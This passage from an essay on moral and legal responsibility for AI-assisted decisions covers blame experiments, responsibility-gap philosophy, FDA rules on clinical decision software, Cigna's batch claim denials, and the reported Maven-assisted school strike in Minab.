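The effect appeared in every experiment, although in the first, people paired with an AI still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility. In the fourth, participants also judged themselves less harshly than they judged a stranger in the same position.

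Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see an AI as less free to choose its actions, and so hold it less responsible. Ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the second experiment. The slider may explain some of the rest. It only let participants divide responsibility between the human and the software, so anyone who thought that software cannot be responsible for anything had to assign it all to the human. A third option, such as the bank or the software's maker, might have reduced the effect, as adding the developer did in Carro and Lagnado's experiment. The researchers also did not preregister their studies, meaning that they did not publish their analysis plans in advance.

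Participants in *Don't blame me* performed a task instead of reading a story, and they felt less responsible when they had no real choice. The 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone. In each, an alarm sounded when the drone got into trouble, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out any others as unsafe. The last round ended in a crash whatever the participant did, so everyone had a failure to judge.

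People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, but those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. People with one action could still refuse it, so they formally made the final decision. But refusing could not save the drone, and across all groups people rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

The group with one action also decided faster and chose correctly more often, because the AI never removed the right answer. A company could therefore make a process safer by removing the supervising human's choices, while leaving that person to approve decisions they do not feel responsible for. Participants did not shift the responsibility to the developer either, since all four groups rated the developer's responsibility about the same.

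These results are compatible with the loan experiments. The loan story didn't say what each team member had done, and people assumed that the human had more freedom than the AI. In the drone task, people could see that they had no useful choice. People felt less responsible when they lost control themselves, but when somebody else lost control, Beckers's participants didn't hold that person less responsible. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, the operator and the shift supervisor at the cheese factory disagreed in much the same way.

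### Radiologists who miss what an AI found

An advisory system can also make its user look worse by leaving a record of correct advice. A randomised study published in the journal *NEJM AI* in May 2025 asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that no AI had been used, some that an AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that an AI had found it. According to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of the mock jurors judged against the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality.

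Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes the study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, warning that radiologists could be worse off legally if they miss something an AI found than if they miss it without using AI. Penn State reports that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had made the same mistake than if it had disagreed.

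There is a reasonable basis for some of this. If software could find the bleed, the bleed was visible, and the radiologist had received a warning. That bears on the knowledge condition, but the warning's weight depends on how often the software is wrong. A radiologist who gets many false alarms has good reason to doubt the next one. The jurors seem to have understood this, because telling them the AI's error rates made them less severe, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

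The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), 282 people read about a radiologist who made the same mistake after looking at the scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one look, compared with 53% after two. The harm was also the same, so participants were probably responding to the radiologist's effort. A hospital could use this result to improve care or only to defend itself in court, since a second look would protect the radiologist even if it never changed a diagnosis or helped a patient.

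### From vignettes to verdicts

In these experiments, people blamed the nearest human most when that person was supposed to catch the machine's mistakes and appeared to have a way to do so. A steering wheel was enough, even if participants doubted that the driver could have used it in time. People blamed the machine or its maker most when no human was supposed to be driving. In Awad's second study, for example, a fully autonomous car or its manufacturer scored 76 and the person riding in it 33. People also blamed a company more when the story said it had done something wrong, such as skipping a safety test.

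Vignettes are probably better evidence about first reactions than about verdicts. A participant reads a few sentences, much like someone reading a news story the day after a crash, which is when Elish expects crumple zones to form. Jurors hear witnesses from both sides and have to agree with one another. The *Benavides* jurors also heard detailed criticism of Autopilot's design. They put most of the responsibility on the driver but still awarded punitive damages against Tesla. Awad and colleagues had predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when both driver and car had failed. The jury's division of responsibility fits that prediction, but the punitive damages do not, and one verdict can't settle the matter.

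The ratings also don't translate into verdicts. A driver's 73 and a machine's 57 come from separate scales and are not shares of fault, and the participants knew that nobody would pay or go to prison because of their answers. To make the consequences more vivid, Nguyen and colleagues explained rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change the compensation. Only 10 of 258 judgments then crossed the threshold for such a change, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not learned of such a rule. Real juries may be more strategic. Nguyen and colleagues cite Eli Best and John Donohue's study of actual verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on a victim in states where doing so would leave the victim with nothing. Those states may differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the rule caused the difference.

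Many cases, like the one against Rafaela Vasquez, never reach a jury. Charges, pleas and settlements decide them, and experiments with mock jurors cannot predict these because prosecutors, lawyers and companies consider their own interests and the cost of a trial.

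## When it is fair to hold the supervising human responsible

People readily blame supervising humans, but philosophers disagree about when this is fair. An invented case helps to compare their answers. A health insurer uses software that recommends whether to pay for a treatment, and a reviewer has to approve each recommendation. She has 20 seconds per case, although reading a whole file would take her ten minutes. In one case, she approves a refusal to pay for an operation. A surgeon's letter near the end of the file shows that the patient needed it urgently, and the delay permanently harms him.

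The reviewer meets the control condition only in a weak sense, because she could have rejected the recommendation. But nothing on her screen distinguished this case from the other 179 that hour, so she had no reason to reject it and does not meet the knowledge condition. If she is not to blame, somebody else may be, but according to the best-known argument about learning machines, sometimes nobody is.

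### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued in roughly these steps:

1. A person is rightly held responsible only for what she controls. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who runs it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
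3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Increasingly, no human expert can supervise the machine, because it has better information, works too fast, or would cost too much to supervise.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be responsible for them.

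He illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. For the third step he imagines a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. Such a lift has to make mistakes to learn, so the mistake does not show that anyone built it badly. He also thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, which leaves society with the gap.

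An obvious remedy is to have an expert check every result and take responsibility for it. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. He dismisses it too quickly, since an expert and a machine together may catch more than either alone. But his point does explain why the reviewer spends only 20 seconds on a file. The insurer bought the software to save on expert time, and it would lose most of that saving if she spent ten minutes on each one.

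The argument is weak where it moves from unpredictability to the absence of responsibility. Suppose the insurer knows that 2% of the software's recommendations are wrong. It can't predict which patients will suffer, but it knows that some will, and people are often responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others. Matthias replies, correctly, that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but a person can be responsible for taking a risk without such a guarantee. He partly concedes the point when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. Moreover, supervision was impossible in the reviewer's case only because somebody had decided how much time to pay for.

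### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, for reasons of its own. His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them "like vermin", he argues, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

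He then considers who that might be. He excludes the programmers, unless they were negligent, because a weapon that learns can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Holding them responsible would be like holding parents responsible for what their grown-up children do. He excludes the commanding officer because the officer's orders influence what the weapon does but don't determine it. He excludes the weapon because punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. Since nobody is left, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

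The commanding officer is the hardest to excuse. Officers who fire long-range artillery know that some shells will miss, and Sparrow accepts that they are responsible for the misses. He thinks this reasoning no longer applies once a weapon really chooses its own targets. But sending out a weapon that nobody controls is also a choice, and a reckless one if the officer knows what it might do. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions without being fully responsible for them. An adult who sends children into battle has done something terrible, whether or not each killing is the adult's own act. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

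Sparrow thought that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem until combat became too fast for people. But he saw that a version of the problem would remain even with human approval. A fighter pilot may decide whether to fire by looking at icons that a computer has marked as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong, and he leaves the question open. The reviewer is in much the same position, since she approves a conclusion that rests on facts she has not seen.

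Sparrow also considers simply assigning responsibility to the officer. This would give the victims someone to hold responsible, but risk "a grave injustice" to an officer who could not control the weapon. He was describing a moral crumple zone that an army might create on purpose, years before Elish named the idea.

### Whether the gap exists

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates such a gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that includes attributing an action to someone, asking someone to answer for it, and holding someone to account. One of these can be missing while the others remain. For example, the wrong refusal may not reflect badly on the reviewer's character or judgment, but the patient can still demand that the insurer explain it and correct the software.

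This reply makes the gap matter less but doesn't remove it. Matthias and Sparrow worried mainly about blame and punishment, and a company could explain everything and pay the victim without having done anything wrong. The dispute is partly about whether that outcome is a problem. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes between writers who doubt that gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think we should worry.

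There is no responsibility gap in the reviewer's case, because whoever set the 20-second limit could have timed how long it takes to read a file. Concluding that nobody was responsible because the software was unpredictable would excuse the person who could most easily have prevented the harm.

### Many hands

Finding the person to blame may be difficult. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers, including the problem of "many hands". On her account, a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. When many people contribute to a result, it becomes hard to say whose action caused it. Nissenbaum and three co-authors revisited the list in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

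At the insurer, engineers trained the software on old decisions, and a designer left the surgeon's letter out of the on-screen summary. One manager bought the system after seeing its average accuracy, and another worked out how many reviewers the budget allowed. Each of them can say, perhaps sincerely, that the mistake happened somewhere else. Nissenbaum feared that nobody would step forward, either because they were puzzled or because they wanted to avoid blame. The other barriers she described make it easier not to step forward. Developers can treat bugs as inevitable, people can blame the computer, and software companies can disclaim liability in their terms of service.

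The reviewer cannot avoid blame in any of these ways. Her name and the time are on the approval, which was the last human act before the harm. An investigator might need months to work out what everyone else contributed but could find her part in a minute. Blaming her also costs the insurer little, because it can retrain or dismiss her without hiring more reviewers or changing the software.

The problem of many hands differs from Matthias's gap, which would remain even if we knew everything that everyone had done. Many hands is largely a problem of evidence, and an investigator can reduce it by asking what each person did and could reasonably have known. Several of them may turn out to be at fault, and the reviewer does not deserve a larger share of the blame because she is visible.

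### Meaningful human control

One way to prevent gaps is to require that people keep "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Policymakers adopted it before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person there may only be pushing a button by reflex when a light comes on. Their definition sets two necessary conditions.

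The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. "System" includes the people and procedures as well as the software. The test is whether the system would respond differently if those reasons or facts were different. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The insurer's process fails in a similar way. A patient who urgently needed the operation and one who did not would both have been refused, because neither the software nor the reviewer took account of the letter.

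This assumes that the relevant reason is to pay for necessary treatment. If the insurer's real aim was to refuse as many claims as possible, the process responded to that aim very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have meaningful control of a system and use it for bad ends. They consider a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to be in control and plainly culpable. The same would be true of an executive who chose 20 seconds so that refusals would go through.

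The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the system's design or use who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for its effects. In their military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the insurer's engineers may know the error rate and assume that reviewers catch the errors. The reviewer knows she will have to answer for her decisions, but nobody has told her the error rate.

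Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is arguably a responsibility gap in the military example. Their definition suggests a stricter answer, at least for the insurer, because it covers people who are in a position to understand. An engineer who could have asked how long reviewers spend on a case was in that position. If a short conversation would have given someone the information they lacked, their ignorance should not count as a responsibility gap.

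The definition explains why the reviewer's approval did not put the process under human control, and it gives a reason to examine the role of people earlier in the chain. It doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant, which its proponents acknowledge is a moral question. It is also compatible with holding the reviewer responsible, a position that three arguments support.

### She accepted the role

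A ship's captain answers for what happens on board, including mistakes the crew makes while the captain is asleep. This seems fair because the captain agreed to it. Matthias's second step uses the same idea, since his operator accepts responsibility by running the machine as the manual describes. The reviewer also took her job voluntarily, and her contract might say that she makes the final decision.

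Her acceptance justifies asking her for an explanation, and she should be able to say what the screen showed her and what she checked. It is a weaker reason to demand an apology or compensation from her. Unlike a captain, who can apologize for the whole ship, the reviewer has no authority to apologize for the insurer. Nor does it make sense for her to pay compensation out of her wages for a process that she did not design and that saved the insurer money.

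Her role justifies blame only if someone could have performed it. Porter and colleagues propose that an assigned responsibility should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Their example is an engineer who cannot both deliver a product on time and make sure it is safe. The reviewer has the same conflict, because reading one file properly would put her 29 cases behind. By agreeing to check the files, she took on a duty to try, but she still did not have time to check them properly. The comparison with a captain also fails here, because a captain can slow down or refuse to leave port.

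In some jobs, people accept consequences for failures that were not their fault, as when a minister resigns over a mistake deep inside a department. That can be fair if the person knew the terms, could have turned the job down, and had power and status in return. Few reviewers have such an arrangement, and even a minister who resigns under one does not deserve punishment.

### She made an earlier choice

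A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is still responsible for the crash because he chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing too, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their second condition on it. They think people who use automated systems have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked, but didn't, may be responsible for a collision he could no longer prevent. They add that designers must not make such checks unreasonably difficult.

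The reviewer's earlier choice might have been to look at her phone, as the operator in Tempe was said to have done. That would be careless, and the insurer could discipline her for it. But if she would have missed the letter even after 20 seconds of careful reading, her carelessness made no difference to this patient. She would deserve blame for neglecting her work but not for his injury. The operator in Tempe had a weaker excuse, because watching the road would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg.

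Perhaps her mistake was to take a job with an impossible workload. That counts against her only if she could have known about the workload when she accepted, and few applicants know how long an insurance file takes to read. She may also have needed the money, and if she had refused, somebody else would have taken the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a well-known case in which an officer will shoot all of his prisoners unless a man called Jim chooses one to die. Following the philosopher Frances Kamm, they trace responsibility for the death to the officer, who created the choice. The manager who set the 20-second limit threatened no one, but he did create the conditions under which the reviewer had to choose.

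The case for holding the reviewer responsible is strongest if she kept quiet. After a week in the job she would know that she could not check the files, and if she went on approving them for a year without telling anyone, she knowingly let a danger continue. That justifies some blame, depending on what she would have risked by speaking up, and she should make an apology of her own. If she did complain and the manager kept the limit, most of the responsibility passes to the manager. Punishment needs a stronger justification than blame. Drunk drivers deserve it because the danger is serious and obvious and they can easily avoid it, but a reviewer who would have lost her job by complaining had no such easy choice.

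### Someone has to answer to the patient

The patient has lost something whether or not anyone was at fault, and Sparrow's point about grieving relatives applies to him too. He is owed an account of what happened. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the press. The actor has to explain and justify what happened, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. The actor need not have caused the harm, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be someone chosen for their ability to pay, their ability to explain, or their position in an organisation.

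This is a good argument for no-fault answerability, and it justifies an explanation, compensation, and an apology that acknowledges the harm. But these should come from the insurer. The reviewer can describe what she did in her 20 seconds, but she can't explain why the software recommended a refusal or why she had so little time, and she probably can't afford the compensation.

The patient's need for an answer is real, but it does not justify blaming or punishing anyone, because it cannot make an innocent person guilty. Sparrow thought it would be unjust to punish the officer for this reason. Compensation doesn't require a guilty person. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He thinks nobody is responsible and that society should share the cost, as it does through taxes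 and insurance. But money from a common fund would not be enough for the patient. He still would not know why he was refused the operation, and the insurer would have little reason to allow more than 20 seconds in future.

### Moral injury

The reviewer may also blame herself. Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates a person's own moral beliefs. The term comes from work with soldiers and veterans. It can affect people who feel guilty about outcomes they could not have prevented, and telling them they did nothing wrong may not help. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams observed that we would try to console the driver, but would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander.

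Kate Devitt, writing about military teams of humans and AI, argues that armed forces may harm good soldiers by making them answer for decisions that machines shape. Armies often explain the deaths of civilians by pointing to "bad apples", who meant to kill them, or "mad apples", who had lost the ability to make decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent people whose decisions an automated system has largely shaped and whom society is then likely to punish. She holds that people whom others have kept uninformed are not to blame unless they prevented themselves from learning more. Such people may still suffer moral injury, or may protect themselves by becoming detached from what they do.

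Devitt makes an argument but does not measure how often either happens. In the loan and drone experiments, people felt more responsible when they worked with an AI partner but less responsible when they had no real choice, so both seem possible. But none of the participants had hurt anyone, so the results are weak evidence about lasting guilt.

An employer may make the reviewer's guilt worse by telling her she is the patient's last protection and then giving her 20 seconds. Making her apologise in public might too, although some people in her position would want to speak to the patient. Devitt proposes that armies treat these effects as a workplace health and safety issue and ask operators how responsible they feel for particular decisions. The insurer could ask its reviewers the same question and tell them how often the software is wrong and which errors nobody expects them to catch.

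## How the advisory label moves responsibility to the user

An insurer can call its software's output a recommendation as long as a reviewer approves it, even if she has only 20 seconds to do so. That description helps to determine who answers for a mistake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes an ordinary case in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on programs that advise clinicians: software that recommends an antibiotic after considering a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Suppose a hospital buys such a program, a doctor accepts its suggestion, and the drug seriously harms a patient. Responsibility can reach the doctor in four steps:

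1. The vendor's contract describes the software as an aid to a professional who makes the decision. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that sellers of hospital software used "hold harmless" clauses. These left hospitals and doctors liable even when the software was at fault, on the theory that a trained professional should catch its errors.
2. The regulator may apply lighter rules, because software that only advises a professional seems less dangerous than software that acts.
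3. The hospital points to the doctor's signature on the prescription as evidence that a qualified person made the choice.
4. The patient's lawyer or the state medical board starts with the person who signed. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations.

As Elish says of moral crumple zones in general, nobody has to lie or scheme for this to happen. Each step is defensible by itself, since the doctor did choose the drug and could have chosen another. But the vendor, the regulator and the hospital all rely on the doctor's check, and possibly none of them makes sure the doctor has time for it.

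The doctor seldom pays the compensation personally. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and doctors carry insurance. But an insurer that settles a claim for a doctor must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals consult when they hire. The vendor's disclaimer doesn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it and can still sue the vendor. Suing the vendor is harder than suing the doctor, partly because American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product under the rules on defective products.

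### When advice is not a medical device

Congress created an exemption for some advisory software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a program is not a medical device, and so escapes FDA regulation, if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
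- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition is close to the knowledge condition for moral responsibility. The FDA recommends that vendors explain in plain language how the software works, what data its developers used, and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or corrupted patient data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary.

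The FDA does not exempt software for time-critical decisions from oversight, because it thinks professionals would lack the time to review the advice properly and would be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. For example, a program that estimates a patient's general risk of future heart trouble can avoid FDA oversight, but one that predicts trouble within 24 hours cannot. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

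A more basic limitation is that the statutory exemption depends on what the software is intended to enable, not on what happens in the hospital. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA writes that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the basis of the advice. But a doctor with a full waiting room may have only seconds to choose a treatment for next month, even though the choice isn't urgent. A vendor can meet the condition by designing for a careful reader, even if the clinicians the hospital employs have no time to be careful. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the advice, but it does not require every developer to do so.

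In January 2026 the FDA also became more lenient about software that offers a single answer. It still reads the law as covering recommendations, not directives, so a program that gives one specific treatment does not strictly qualify. But it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The antibiotic program is one of its examples. A doctor who sees one drug has no alternative on the screen to compare it with, but can still prescribe something else.

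### The case for the exemption

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency did not ask for public comment beforehand, which was unusual for changes of this size. Another law firm, McDermott Will & Schulte, expects more products to reach the market without FDA review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026).

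There are good reasons to exempt some software. Doctors have always used textbooks and guidelines that no device regulator approved, and much of the exempt software does similar work faster. It warns of drug interactions, flags duplicate test orders, and reminds doctors when patients are due for screening. If these programs needed FDA clearance, vendors might update them less often or never build them, and patients would lose useful warnings. A doctor who understands the advice may also be better protected from its errors than one who uses an approved device without knowing how it works.

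The exemption doesn't protect vendors from lawsuits either, and may sometimes expose them to more. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks many state-law claims against its maker. A vendor whose software never went through approval cannot use that defence. But most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that seldom provides the defence, so the added exposure is probably small.

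These arguments are strongest for advice that a doctor can check quickly against something familiar. A warning about two drugs takes a moment to verify. A prioritised list of cancer drugs can also be exempt, but verifying it might take an hour if the doctor had to read the underlying studies. The vendor can say in both cases that it provided the basis for its advice, but the doctor is likely to have reviewed that basis only in the first.

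In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Tom Lawton, Zoe Porter and colleagues object to the usual arrangement, in which an AI system recommends a treatment and the clinician accepts or rejects it. They think this reduces clinicians to a "sanity check" on the software while leaving them legally accountable for the result. It also leaves less room for what clinicians do best, which is working out with patients what those patients want. They favour other arrangements, such as software that supplies information for that conversation without recommending a treatment.

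Their argument is about legal risk, not a count of doctors who have lost cases, and lawsuits over AI advice are still rare. Their worry is consistent with how mock jurors judged radiologists who missed an abnormality that an AI had found, but it doesn't apply equally to every case. A doctor who had ten minutes to consider the advice, a clear explanation of it and good reason to doubt it should answer for following it, whatever the vendor's contract says.

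### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had signed denials of more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Together, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied around 60,000 requests in a month.

Cigna's software, PXDX, checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was on a list of those the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a doctor signed the denial, usually as part of a batch and without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Many states require a doctor to be involved before an insurer can refuse payment on medical grounds, and the signatures let Cigna say that one had been.

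Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple sorting tool without AI, which it had used for years to speed up payment for common and fairly cheap tests. The reviews took place after treatment, so the company said they did not deny anyone care. The point about AI is fair, and it shows that the problem doesn't depend on advanced software. If the rule is clear and correct, having a doctor read the file may add little. But the patients still got the bills, and a list of codes can't settle whether a test was necessary in their own case. Cigna predicted in its own documents that only about 5% of patients would appeal one type of denial.

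Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). Their health plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed. He held that Cigna could not reasonably read those words as letting an algorithm decide while a doctor approved the results in batches. Because he was ruling only on whether the case could proceed, he assumed the patients' account was true.

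The Cigna case goes only part of the way through the four steps. The company pointed to its doctors' signatures, but the patients sued the company, not the doctors. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told Rucker and Armstrong in 2024 that her managers tracked her speed and threatened to fire her for being too slow. Cigna said it expected thorough and independent reviews. If Day's account is right, the company was more willing to discipline a doctor for reading the files than for signing denials without reading them.

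### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

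The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an American official gave a similar account and said the cause was probably an error in the intelligence on the target list.

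The Pentagon also used AI heavily in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they had relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program, and it uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). It would therefore be unsurprising if Maven was involved in this strike, but that alone would not show that it caused the mistake.

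### What is disputed about the software's part

Early accounts blamed people. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the base had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades, and that analysts had missed the school or failed to record it. He argued that AI might even have prevented the strike, because an internet search would have found the school.

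Later reports complicated this. According to a Los Angeles Times story summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's computer systems were not connected. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains that those warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

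The most direct evidence about Maven comes from people involved in the internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes, they said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards site, and Maven then included it among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted those recommendations too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The military's specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. A French account of the same reporting, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI in its headline, but its text gives overuse of Maven as only one of several contributing causes.

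The early and later accounts are largely compatible. People created the false label and failed to correct it, and the software may then have passed it on as a recommendation, at a speed that left little time to question it. Whether Maven made the strike more likely depends on whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. It might not have, since the label had survived about ten years of human work. But the CNN report implies that somebody knew the intelligence needed checking and chose to move quickly instead.

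All of this rests on anonymous sources, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their departments. The officer in charge of the inquiry into the Iran school strike submitted a first version of the report in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent (2026), and Central Command kept it. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. By 26 November, after the elections, the Pentagon still had not released the findings, according to *Newsweek*.

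### "A human made the final decision"

Officials and companies have stressed the human's role. Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, though this was his opinion, not a finding. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

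Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had credited the technology, along with the troops, with making 2,000 strikes possible in 48 hours. Both statements can be true, because a program can work quickly and as designed. But if Palantir's software made that pace possible, it also helped create the conditions in which people had to review the targets.

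The officials may well be right that a human approved the strike, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. But that person may have had no way to know that the target was a school. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it was military. Such a reviewer could have refused, which meets the control condition, but perhaps did not meet the knowledge condition. Somebody who dismissed warnings about old intelligence would be much harder to excuse, especially if they were senior enough to allow more time. The laws of war make a similar distinction. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them.

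The advisory label also affects which military rules apply. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets special testing and review requirements for weapons, but generally not for software that only proposes targets to a person. This exclusion resembles the FDA's exemption, except that nobody has to show that the user can review the basis of the advice.

Devitt warns that while operators take the punishment, those who build and run the decision system may face little accountability. She draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes accidental harm to civilians from "systemic" harm, which results from an army's rules, procedures and training. Crawford argues that armies tend to misclassify systemic harm as accidental. If the reports are accurate, the harm at Minab was largely systemic, since old records, unconnected computers, missing specialists and haste all contributed.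 An inquiry that blamed only the last person to approve the target, or only the software, would miss most of these causes. Critics who blamed AI in the first days of the war risked missing them too.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data-protection law can move responsibility in the opposite direction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On 7 December 2023, the EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by having a person sign the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company.

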